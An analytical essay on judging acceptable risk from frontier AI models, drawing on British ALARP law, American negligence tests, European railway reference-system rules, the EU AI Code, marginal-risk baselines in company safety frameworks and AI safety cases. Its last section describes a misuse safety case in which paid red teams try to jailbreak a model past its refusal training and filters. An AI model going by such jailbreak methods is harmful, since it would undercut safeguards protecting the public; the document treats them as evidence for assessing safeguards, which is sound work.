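Finally, the assessor could use an upper and a lower limit, as British regulators do. If a model's estimated risk falls between them, Koessler and colleagues suggest making approval depend on specific measures, such as gathering more information or reducing the risk as far as possible. If the gap between the limits is wide enough, a tenfold error in the estimate is less likely to turn a rejection into an unconditional approval. The decision also depends more on what else the developer could do and what it would cost.

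## Judging by cost: has everything reasonably practicable been done?

An assessor can find a developer's safeguards inadequate without saying how much risk is acceptable, by naming another safeguard that the developer should have added. British safety law works mainly this way. It requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a phrase whose accepted meaning comes from a court case about a coal mine.

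### Edwards v National Coal Board

A miner named Edwards died when the side of an underground road gave way. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a summary of the case, explains that the Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to secure the roof and sides of every underground road. The owner could avoid liability only by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable". The National Coal Board argued that shoring up every road would cost too much, but in 1949 the Court of Appeal ruled against the Board.

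In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has done enough only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

The "reasonably practicable" test favours safety more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis does, where a measure is worth taking only if its benefits at least equal its costs. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* tells inspectors to presume that the employer will take a measure, even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth, unless the employer can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

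Most real decisions fall between those two. The courts have given no authoritative guidance on where the line is, and HSE has no formula for it. The usual rules of thumb, called disproportion factors, were not derived from anything and go back to the inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, recounts in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested there that costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested a factor of about two if the risk was low and about ten if it was high.

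Britain may drop its "gross disproportion" test. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), the Supreme Court called the test an "unjustified gloss" on a law that requires only what is reasonably practicable. Law firm Burges Salmon's commentary *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* reports that a government-commissioned review of nuclear regulation has proposed replacing it with a test of what is "proportionate". The government supported all 47 of the review's recommendations in March 2026, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026). An assessor of AI risk who uses a disproportion factor should state and defend it, since British law may not support it for much longer.

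### The outer bands still need numbers

HSE divides risk into three bands, which restrict where this weighing applies. Above the upper limit, an operator must reduce the risk "almost irrespective of cost". Between the limits, the operator must justify not reducing the risk further, and in more depth the closer the risk is to the upper limit. Below the lower limit, following up-to-date codes and standards is usually enough. The legal duty is the same in all three bands, but regulators put the most pressure on operators in the top band.

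An assessor can manage without a number only by assuming that the risk is in the middle band, between the upper and lower limits. Without the upper limit, a developer could defend an enormous risk on the ground that reducing it would be expensive, and without the lower limit, an assessor could demand one safeguard after another against a trivial risk. British ministers have mostly left officials to set these limits for nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) complained that "Regulators have had to fill this gap" and asked the government to define tolerable risk itself.

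### How an inspector reaches a verdict

ONR reduces the test to two questions: what more could the operator do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do it? An inspector works through them roughly as follows:

1. Check for relevant good practice, meaning the controls that regulators accept as satisfying the law in similar circumstances. Sources range from official codes to unwritten industry custom. "Good" does not mean "best", which is more than the law requires.
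2. Ask for a list of further options, starting with the safest and including partial measures and combinations. Removing a hazard is better than controlling it, and engineered protection is better than instructions to staff.
3. Weigh the sacrifice each option involves against the risk it would remove. Professional judgement often settles this. If it doesn't, convert both sides into money.
4. Change the doubtful assumptions and see whether the answer changes.
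5. Require every option, or combination of options, that survives. HSE, in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an older note on major-hazard sites, told inspectors not to accept a less protective option because it was much cheaper.

For the virology model, good practice might mean training it to refuse dangerous requests and adding a filter. Other options could include leaving the most dangerous papers out of the training data, adding a second filter, checking customers' identities and protecting the model from theft. Leaving out the papers would rank first because it removes part of the hazard. A ban in the terms of service would rank last because, like an instruction to staff, it relies on people to comply.

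In most cases ONR does not expect a cost comparison, and it never accepts one as the whole argument. An operator can't use one to excuse an intolerable risk, or to reject good practice unless it has an equally good alternative. The operator's ability to afford a measure is also irrelevant, so a start-up would have to meet the same standard as Google.

HSE's older procedure treated a risk as ALARP if neither the inspector nor the operator could think of another measure that seemed reasonable on its face. A risk could therefore pass because both had overlooked a reasonable measure. This is a problem for an AI assessor, because the people who know most about what else a developer could do generally work for the developer.

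### A worked example

Suppose an AI developer could add a safeguard that halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe. All of these figures are assumptions:

- The chance is now 1 in 10,000 a year.
- The catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, and no other harm counts.
- Preventing one death is worth £2 million.
- The disproportion factor is 10.
- The risk is in the middle band.

Without the safeguard, an average of one person would die each year (10,000 ÷ 10,000). Halving the chance saves an average of 0.5 lives a year, worth £1 million. With a factor of 10, the developer must add the safeguard if it costs up to £10 million a year.

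The next table changes only the starting probability, by a hundredfold each way.

| Yearly chance before the safeguard | Expected lives saved per year | Value of those lives | Highest cost the developer must bear per year | Verdict on a safeguard costing £5 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 | £100 million | £1 billion | Required |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | £1 million | £10 million | Required |
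| 1 in a million | 0.005 | £10,000 | £100,000 | Not required |

The ceiling varies by a factor of 10,000. HSE warned its inspectors that estimates of accident rates at industrial sites could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and estimates for AI are probably worse. The value assigned to a life affects the ceiling much less. HSE used about £1.65 million in 2008, and American agencies commonly use more than $10 million. Using the American figure would raise every ceiling about fourfold.

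An assessor can make the uncertainty more manageable by calculating the probability at which a safeguard becomes worth its cost. This is 1 in 20,000 a year for the £5 million safeguard and 1 in a million a year for one that costs £100,000. The assessor then only has to judge whether the true probability is higher, which may be clear for a cheap safeguard even from a very rough estimate.

HSE also told inspectors to err on the side of caution when there was good reason to think that serious harm might occur and the science was too uncertain for a cost comparison to rule a measure out confidently. Under this rule, a developer who could say only that its risk was somewhere in the table would have to add the £5 million safeguard. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the company, and an AI assessor who copies the rule should say that this is a choice about fairness.

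The last assumption, that the risk is in the middle band, may be the weakest. Under the extended British criterion for societal risk, F = 0.01 ÷ N, the upper limit for 10,000 deaths is 1 in a million a year. HSE's guidance for chemical sites, since withdrawn, assumed the same slope. The risks in the first two rows of the table are far above that limit, so the developer would have to cut the risk or stop, almost regardless of cost.

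Individual risk gives the opposite result. If the victims could be anyone in the world, a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths gives each person about a 1 in 8 billion chance of dying each year, far below the level that Britain treats as broadly acceptable. British practice doesn't clearly favour the stricter test of societal risk, because under the withdrawn guidance HSE did not enforce reductions in purely societal risks. An assessor has to choose which kind of risk counts before comparing costs.

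### The American version

American negligence law involves a similar weighing without the tilt. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident, P, the size of the loss, L, and the burden of preventing it, B. The owner was negligent if

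B < P × L

In the worked example, the safeguard reduces P × L by £1 million a year, so under the Hand formula the developer would have to spend up to £1 million, a tenth of the ALARP ceiling. This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with a disproportion factor of 1. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* tries to resolve the apparent conflict between the two approaches. A factor above 1 is easier to defend when the people who would die are not the ones who profit, as with most catastrophic risks from AI. The argument against a higher factor is that the extra money might save more lives elsewhere.

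The two systems also differ in who has to prove what, and when. An American plaintiff usually sues after an injury and has to prove that the defendant was careless. In Britain the duty applies before anything has gone wrong, and the operator has to show that a further measure was not reasonably practicable. The timing matters for catastrophes, because a company that caused 10,000 deaths might not have enough money to compensate the families.

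Hand also refused to let an industry set its own standard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to pick up the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device. By the same reasoning, an AI developer couldn't defend a missing safeguard just by showing that its rivals lacked it too.

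Some AI bills have used the language of negligence. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, included a similar prohibition. The version that takes effect in January 2027 relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports instead.

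Whether a risk is "material", the word used in SB 53, depends on its size, but whether it is "unreasonable" also depends on what the developer could have done about it and perhaps on how useful the model is. Neither bill set a disproportion factor or a value for a life, so if a safeguard cost £5 million in the worked example, a developer could cite the Hand formula to justify leaving it out, and an assessor could cite ALARP to justify requiring it.

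### When good practice barely exists

British regulators settle most cases at the first step, by comparing an operator's controls with good practice that HSE has recognised after consulting employers, unions and other interested groups. Frontier AI has no equivalent set of recognised practices. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus and find that some emerging safety practices may undermine established risk management. They add that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

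HSE says that the operator of a new technology should follow whatever good practice applies and then work out from first principles what else it could reasonably do. A lack of good practice therefore doesn't excuse the developer, but it makes the developer's case depend more on the cost comparison, which ONR does not trust enough to accept on its own.

An assessor can deal with part of this by naming a provisional baseline and giving reasons for it. Protecting a model from theft, for example, is largely computer security, for which other industries already have standards. Copying the most cautious AI company would be harder to justify, since HSE warns that a measure doesn't become reasonably practicable just because a few employers have adopted it.

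A baseline can also rise over time. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found that operators and regulators often treated good practice as compulsory, so each new plant could raise the standard for the next, even without a clear link to increased risk. When Hitachi-GE brought a proven reactor design to Britain, some inspectors challenged the position of its spent fuel pool. They cited a 30-centimetre limit on lifting fuel at Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after considerable delay and expense. In AI, the richest developer could raise the standard in a similar way by adopting safeguards that no other developer can afford.

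### Delay and lost ground

ONR lets operators count lost profit as a cost, and for AI this could outweigh everything else in the calculation. Suppose a company expects a new model to earn £10 million a day for a year. If testing a safeguard delays release by one day, the lost profit alone could reach the worked example's ceiling of £10 million a year.

But ONR counts only the additional loss. If the model still earns for a full year, starting a day later, the company has only postponed its income. At the Treasury's recommended discount rate of 3.5% a year, the delay costs about £350,000. The company loses the full £10 million only if it never recovers those sales, perhaps because customers have gone to a rival. An assessor can ask for evidence that the sales would be lost and publish the verdict under both assumptions.

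Developers may also argue that delay would hold back medical research or let another country take the lead. ONR excludes costs and risks outside the operator's own undertaking. It also believes it has no lawful authority to weigh matters like "defence of the realm" or "keeping the lights on". By contrast, the Ministry of Defence (2019) counts lost defence capability as a cost when it judges its own risks, which makes sense because defence is its job.

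A private assessor has no such responsibility and should leave national advantage out of the calculation and say so openly. A government could then take that advantage into account. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce similarly says that regulators can't consider the benefits of low-carbon electricity in individual decisions, but that ministers should when they decide how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

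### As low as practicable, and still too high

A developer might do everything reasonable and still leave a large risk, for example if no known security measure would stop a determined foreign government from stealing its model. ONR accepts that a risk can be both ALARP and unacceptable. Under the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, which covers rocket launches, the regulator must be satisfied that the applicant has taken all reasonable steps and must separately decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

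The cost test is good at finding missing safeguards, but it will almost never stop a release, even if "don't release the model" is included as an option. That option would cost everything the company expected to earn from the model. In the worked example, even preventing the catastrophe altogether would justify spending only £20 million a year, so a model that earned billions would always pass. Fixing this requires an upper limit on risk, not just stated assumptions. Without such a limit, an assessor can report knowing of no further reasonable measure, but shouldn't call the model safe enough.

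### Putting a price on extinction

The same arithmetic gives strange results for extinction. If a safeguard halved a 1 in a million yearly chance that everyone would die, it would save 4,000 expected lives a year, worth £8 billion, and the developer would have to spend up to £80 billion a year on it. At Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million, the most the developer would have to spend would be £800 million a year. At 1 in 1,000, the yearly risk that his comparisons imply for today's AI, it would be £80 trillion, close to the world's yearly economic output.

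Economists usually base the value of a life on what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death, while the rest of the world carries on. Multiplying that value by the world's 8 billion people gives £16 quadrillion, more than a hundred times what the world produces in a year. The total also leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later.

An assessor can still use the calculation to support a finding that a developer has done too little, provided that they can defend a minimum estimate of the probability. If a safeguard is required even when only people now alive are counted, counting future generations strengthens the case for it. The calculation can't show that a developer has done enough, because a safeguard that looks too expensive when only people now alive are counted might be worth its cost if future people were counted too.

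## Judging by comparison with a reference system

An assessor can avoid choosing a risk limit by asking whether the new system is at least as safe as one that people already accept. The assessor then relies on those people's judgement of how much risk is tolerable. European railway engineers have long worked this way, and several AI companies have put a looser version of this comparison into their safety frameworks.

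### The railway rules

The French principle is called GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good", where "globally" means overall. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition under which a new system "must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art". Ziosi and colleagues describe a related rule, "globally at least equivalent", which allows risk to rise in one place if it falls by at least as much elsewhere. For example, a new train could have slightly more dangerous doors if its better brakes prevented at least as many deaths as the doors added.

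German engineers compare a new system's risk with ordinary death rates, using a principle called minimum endogenous mortality that appears in the European railway standard EN 50126. The principle starts from the age group least likely to die, children of about 5 to 15, whose yearly chance of death it puts at 2 in 10,000. It then assumes that each person is exposed to about 20 technical systems and allows each system a twentieth of that risk, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Dutch planners started from nearly the same age group and arrived at a limit ten times stricter. Unlike the French limit, the German one does not tighten when trains improve.

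The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) governs significant changes to railways across the EU. The company proposing the change, such as a train operator or a manufacturer, must list the hazards and show that the risk from each is acceptable on at least one of three grounds:

1. The company follows a relevant code of practice that the railway industry widely recognises.
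2. The system is at least as safe as a similar reference system.
3. The company estimates the risk and compares it with criteria based on EU or national law. If a technical failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, for example, the company can stop reducing the risk once it shows that the failure happens at most once in a billion operating hours.

The company chooses the ground, and the assessor may not impose a different one.

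A reference system has to meet four conditions. Experience must have shown that it is acceptably safe, and it must still be safe enough to win approval today. Its functions and connections to other equipment, its operating conditions and its physical environment must also be similar to those of the new system. Wherever the two systems differ, the company must show that the new one is at least as safe, or add further measures.

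An AI developer would have trouble with all three grounds. Recognised good practice barely exists. The Regulation requires a risk estimate to be robust enough that minor changes in its assumptions don't lead to significantly different safety requirements, and the virology model's estimate falls far short of that. A reference system looks more promising, but even decades of use without an attack would prove little about so small a risk, and frontier models are rarely in use for that long.

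### What the railway assessor checks and signs

The Regulation requires an independent assessment even when codes of practice cover every hazard. The company usually appoints the assessment body, which may be part of the same organisation if it meets the tests of independence and competence. A national body must normally have accredited or recognised it. Its work has three parts:

1. Understand the change thoroughly from the company's documents.
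2. Examine the company's processes for managing safety and quality, unless someone has already certified them.
3. Examine how the company applied those processes while designing and carrying out the change.

The assessment body then writes a report covering its plan, the scope and limits of its work, any breaches of the Regulation, its recommendations and its conclusions. The body judges whether the company applied the risk process suitably and whether the results are sound. But the company signs the declaration that all identified hazards and their risks "are controlled to an acceptable level". The company also decides what to do about the body's conclusions, though it must justify and document any disagreement.

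This division of labour would suit many AI assessors, who could report on whether a developer had made a comparison properly without having to declare the risk acceptable themselves. It works for railways because the reference system has already satisfied a regulator. If nobody had approved the reference model, an AI assessor could still confirm that the comparison was made properly, but that would not show that the risk was acceptable.

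### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies a reference system to AI. The Code is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties for the riskiest general-purpose models. It lets developers do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model", with the comparison made separately for each kind of risk.

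A model can serve as the reference if:

- it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office;
- the developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

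The new model must also meet three conditions. First, it must have no reasonably foreseeable route to harm that differs materially from the reference's. Second, it must score no higher than the reference on relevant quick tests of ability, although the developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Third, it must have no known difference from the reference, for instance in design or safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially. The developer must allow a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference.

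*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) at the same time. If the company can demonstrate that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it shouldn't have to repeat all the work for Sonnet. This is sensible, because a smaller virology model that knows less and has the same filter is probably no more dangerous than the larger one. The comparison would no longer hold if the company weakened the filter because the smaller model seemed harmless.

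A developer whose new model qualifies under the Code doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release, give outside researchers free access to the model afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies on every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates that the Code requires for a developer's most capable models. Unlike the Code, railways keep the independent assessor when a company relies on a reference system. The developer mostly decides for itself whether its model qualifies, so if it gets the comparison wrong, it could also exempt itself from scrutiny by the people most likely to find the error.

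The first condition for a reference model also contains a value judgement. A model sold before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having passed the Code's full assessment, unless there is another reason to doubt it. The drafters in effect treated the risks of models already on the market as acceptable, much as HSE did when it based a limit on the plants already operating at Canvey Island. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

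### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

AI developers more often make such comparisons in terms of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. Williams and colleagues think this is generally sensible because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to measure the total risk well. A tester who can't estimate the yearly chance of a biological attack can still give two groups of biology graduates the same laboratory task, let only one group use the new model, and measure how much better that group does.

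The answer depends on what the second group is allowed to use. Ziosi and colleagues find that some developers compare their models with human performance, and others with the world at some earlier date, their own previous model or a competitor's model. The lack of a shared baseline makes their results hard to compare and can create a false sense of safety. Ziosi and colleagues class this as a failure of implementation, by which they mean that experts broadly agree on what to do but organisations aren't doing it.

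*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It reports that developers' policies do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people was 10 in a million before modern AI, is 40 in a million with the models now on sale, and would be 45 in a million if a company released one more. Suppose also that the limit on added risk is 10 in a million. The new model passes against the post-AI baseline, since it adds 5 in a million, but fails against the pre-AI baseline, since the increase is then 35 in a million. The post-AI baseline treats the 30 in a million that earlier models added as already accepted, although nobody may ever have decided to accept it.

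### When competitors set the baseline

As of October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models, according to Williams and colleagues. The wording below comes from the versions then in force.

| Company | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would press for US regulation |
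| OpenAI | Another developer's model has "high or critical capability" without comparable safeguards | OpenAI could "adjust accordingly" and would say so publicly |
| Google DeepMind | The model's abilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security | The required level of security may change |
| Meta | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Only such a model can reach the critical threshold |
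| Microsoft | "The marginal capability uplift" over other tools, including open-weight models that anyone can download | Competitors' models may affect the assessment |
| Amazon | "Uplift" beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools" | The tools may include competitors' models |

These clauses spread quickly. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a similar exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind added their own in early 2025. In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a more sweeping sentence that had made its protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

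Anthropic and OpenAI justify their clauses by arguing that a company's safeguards achieve little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. This argument is strongest for theft, because a thief would gain nothing by stealing a model when a more capable one is free to download. The EU Code exempts models from its security commitments in that case. Williams and colleagues note that the Code is less clear on whether developers may reason this way about other safeguards, such as filters.

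For filters, a company would have to show that the competitor's model has crossed the same capability threshold, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Each of these is difficult to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it could not say for certain whether the model had passed a threshold. Competitors may keep some safeguards secret, and a tester may not be able to detect them from the model's answers. A company under commercial pressure can easily overrate the abilities of a competitor's model and underrate its safeguards, and both mistakes make lowering the company's own safeguards seem more justified.

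Total risk may also rise even if the company gets the comparison right. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people using poorly protected models, and attackers may combine several models.

OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", so the weakest developer's safeguards determine the minimum. If the competitor's filter lets half of all attackers through, a filter that lets 49% through is more protective. If Meta's wording is read literally, two models that could each enable the same attack would both fall short of the critical threshold, because neither would "uniquely" enable it. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the wording in practice.

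The French railway rule requires a reference system good enough to be approved today, whereas competitor clauses compare against a competitor's model that lacks the safeguards the company thinks necessary. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They find similar reasoning in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus that many others already hold may add little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

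### Ten small steps

A comparison with the previous model can go wrong even if every developer measures perfectly. Suppose a company may release a model if it is no more than 10% riskier than the last one. The original carries a 1 in 200,000 chance a year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and each successor adds 10% to its predecessor's risk. After ten successors the risk is

1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

times the original. The table shows how the successors do under three different rules.

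| Successor | Risk compared with the original | Yearly chance | At most 10% above the previous model | At most 10% above the original | Below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.10 times | 1 in 182,000 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2nd | 1.21 times | 1 in 165,000 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 5th | 1.61 times | 1 in 124,000 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 8th | 2.14 times | 1 in 93,000 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
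| 10th | 2.59 times | 1 in 77,000 | Pass | Fail | Fail |

A company that releases six models a year would reach the tenth in 20 months. If five companies took turns, each using the latest model on the market as its baseline, they would need only two releases each. A stricter rule that allowed "no detectable increase" might not help, because nobody can detect a 10% change in a risk they can estimate only to within a factor of nine.

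Companies could also exploit the rule. *marginal risk is bs*, a forum post that attacks the concept, points out that a developer can reduce the marginal risk of each release by making smaller, more frequent releases, without slowing its overall pace. A model 21% riskier than the last would fail the 10% rule, but if the company released an intermediate model first, both releases could pass. The post suggests that a limit on the rate of increase would make more sense, though its author had not seen anyone propose one.

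Railway regulators anticipated this problem. When a company decides whether a change is significant enough for the full process, it must also count all recent safety-related changes it judged too small. The European Commission (2013) explained that the purpose is to assess whether "the totality of such changes" is significant. Under that rule, an AI company assessing its tenth successor would have to count the whole increase since the last full assessment, which is 159% in the example, rather than only the latest 10%.

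The EU's AI Code may also offer some protection. A reference model released after July 2025 must have gone through the full assessment, so a model excused from parts of it as "similarly safe" seems unable to serve as the reference for the next one. But developers can fully assess each new model and still accept a little more risk each time.

A fixed baseline stops the drift, as the fifth column of the table shows, but it becomes harder to use over time. Testers recreating the conditions of 2023 would need volunteers who hadn't learned anything from later AI models. The world's defences may also have improved since then, in which case a model could add more risk than the original did even though total risk fell. And if many models offer the same dangerous help, comparing each one with a pre-AI baseline attributes the whole increase to each of them.

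A cap on total risk deals with the danger more directly, but it requires a numerical threshold, which the comparison was supposed to make unnecessary, and a government to divide the allowance among developers. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* makes the more modest recommendation that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. An assessor can insist now that developers state their baseline, and can ask for the result against both baselines.

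### Would one developer's restraint make a difference?

Developers can reply that strict safeguards on one model may not lower the total risk at all. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* gave a simple example. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed decides humanity's fate, and each has only a 10% chance of having made its AI safe enough. The chance of disaster is

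(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28%

With two developers it would be 86.4%. If one developer dropped out, the risk would fall by less than three percentage points.

The arithmetic is right, and the post's author conceded that dividing the total risk by the number of developers had been too simple. But each of the three developers can make the same argument. Their contributions of 2.88 points each add up to 8.64, but the risk would fall by 89.28 points if all three stopped. Measuring marginal risk assigns most of the danger to no one here, because each developer takes the others' behaviour as given. The problem largely disappears when the risks are small and independent. If each developer had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, their contributions would add up to almost the total risk.

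The post also makes a moral objection. If a laboratory's poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, the fact that another laboratory is equally careless doesn't make its conduct acceptable. A developer might answer that its participation does some good, for example by giving a more careful company influence over the technology. The developer should have to defend that claim separately, since a small marginal risk doesn't show that the benefit is real.

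Since version 3 of its policy, which replaced the version quoted in the table of competitor clauses, Anthropic has separated what it commits to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and has asked what the risk would be if all developers behaved alike. In the three-developer example, the answer is 89.28%, not 2.88 points. No company can make its own conduct look safe by pointing to the others, because the question assumes that they behave the same way.

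This separation lets an assessor judge whether a company has kept its own commitments and, separately, whether the total risk is acceptable. A competitor clause tends to blur these two findings. Anthropic could keep every commitment it has made for itself while the risk from an industry of similar companies remained too high. An assessor examining its risk reports should then state both findings, and should not conclude from the company's compliance that the total risk is acceptable.

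## Judging by argument: safety cases and the standard of proof

An assessor can also ask the developer for a safety case, a written argument that its model is safe enough, and look for flaws in that argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in versions of their safety frameworks.

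A safety case gives the assessor a specific argument to accept or reject. The assessor can look for a step that doesn't follow, or a test that shows less than the developer thinks. It helps less in deciding how much risk is acceptable, because the developer often chooses the claim it argues for.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is what the developer must show, for example that a risk is below some threshold. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence supports the smallest claims. The scope gives the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the model and for how long.

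For the virology model, the objective might be to show that the yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people is below 1 in 100,000. Three sub-claims could support this: few attackers get past the filter, few of those finish the laboratory work, and nobody steals the model. The developer must explain why these three are enough. Its evidence for the first could be 300 full-scale trial attacks that all failed. If it also assumes that its staff never switch the filter off, it must list that assumption so that an assessor can challenge it.

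The top claim in a safety case has to be about safety itself. A developer that shows only that it followed good testing procedures has not made a safety case, because it could follow them and still produce a dangerous model.

Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, using either Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York, or Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), developed by the London consultancy Adelard.

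| What the box contains | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| A statement the developer must show | Goal | Claim |
| The reason why the boxes below are enough | Strategy | Argument |
| A test result, analysis or other record | Solution | Evidence |
| Background the reader must accept | Context, assumption or justification | Usually a further claim, or a note |

The word "argument" can cause confusion because in CAE it means one link between a claim and its support, whereas GSN users apply it to the whole structure. The links matter most to an assessor, since a developer can easily put a true statement under a claim that the statement doesn't support. Feakins and colleagues criticize one AI example in CAE for placing evidence directly under the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument in between.

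### Why Britain required them offshore

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded. The platform's internal walls could hold back a fire but not an explosion, and neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline, which fed the blaze. The disaster killed 167 people.

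Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. Offshore rules then mostly required operators to install specific equipment, and inspectors checked that it was there. An operator could pass without working out how a fire might spread or how the crew would escape. Cullen recommended that each operator identify the major hazards on its own platform and show the regulator that it had controlled them. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 made this a legal requirement, and an operator could not run a platform until HSE had accepted its safety case.

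Buhl and colleagues think the same approach suits frontier AI because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules, and the few companies developing it are fairly rich and know more about it than any regulator. But the comparison is limited, since engineers in 1992 understood oil fires much better than anyone now understands a frontier model.

### An AI safety case under review

The most complete public example for AI is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). It describes a hypothetical developer whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper doesn't specify the kind of harm, but several details concern pathogens, so the case fits the virology model well. The developer argues that its safeguards are good enough, since it can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

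The novice is a lone attacker with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The safeguards include training the model to refuse, filters on questions and answers, identity checks, bans, and rewards for anyone who reports a jailbreak, a way of tricking the model into answering. The developer gathers its evidence in four steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers what an attacker would need to ask.
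2. A paid red team, people who play the attacker, tries to get answers. The developer records how long each answer takes them.
3. Other testers measure how much time a ban would cost an attacker, and the developer adds it.
4. A mathematical model turns the extra time into an estimate of risk.

The last step uses the formula

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds. Safeguards lower p(t) by slowing attackers down. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and could get them from an unprotected model in 20 days. If the safeguards add 180 days, the attacker needs 200 days to reach the same chance of success. If only 1 attacker in 20 would persist that long, the safeguards stop the other 19.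 The developer calculates R with the protected model, subtracts R for a world without the model, and treats the difference as the added risk.

The argument, slightly simplified, looks like this:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The model does not increase this class of risk above a threshold, T | All the claims below |
| It could do so only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' judgement of the model's test results |
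| The tests give a cautious estimate of risk for the next month | A skilled, well-paid red team, experts' judgement and simulations |
| That estimate is below T | The formula |
| The developer will correct any rise in risk within a month | Its own written policies |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Its policies, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them |

Much of the support for a safety case is expert judgement, which outsiders may find hard to check in biology. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about malicious actors and the technical difficulties they face is confidential, and that the weapons are often too dangerous to test. An assessor might have to review the experts' reasoning in private and publish only the verdict.

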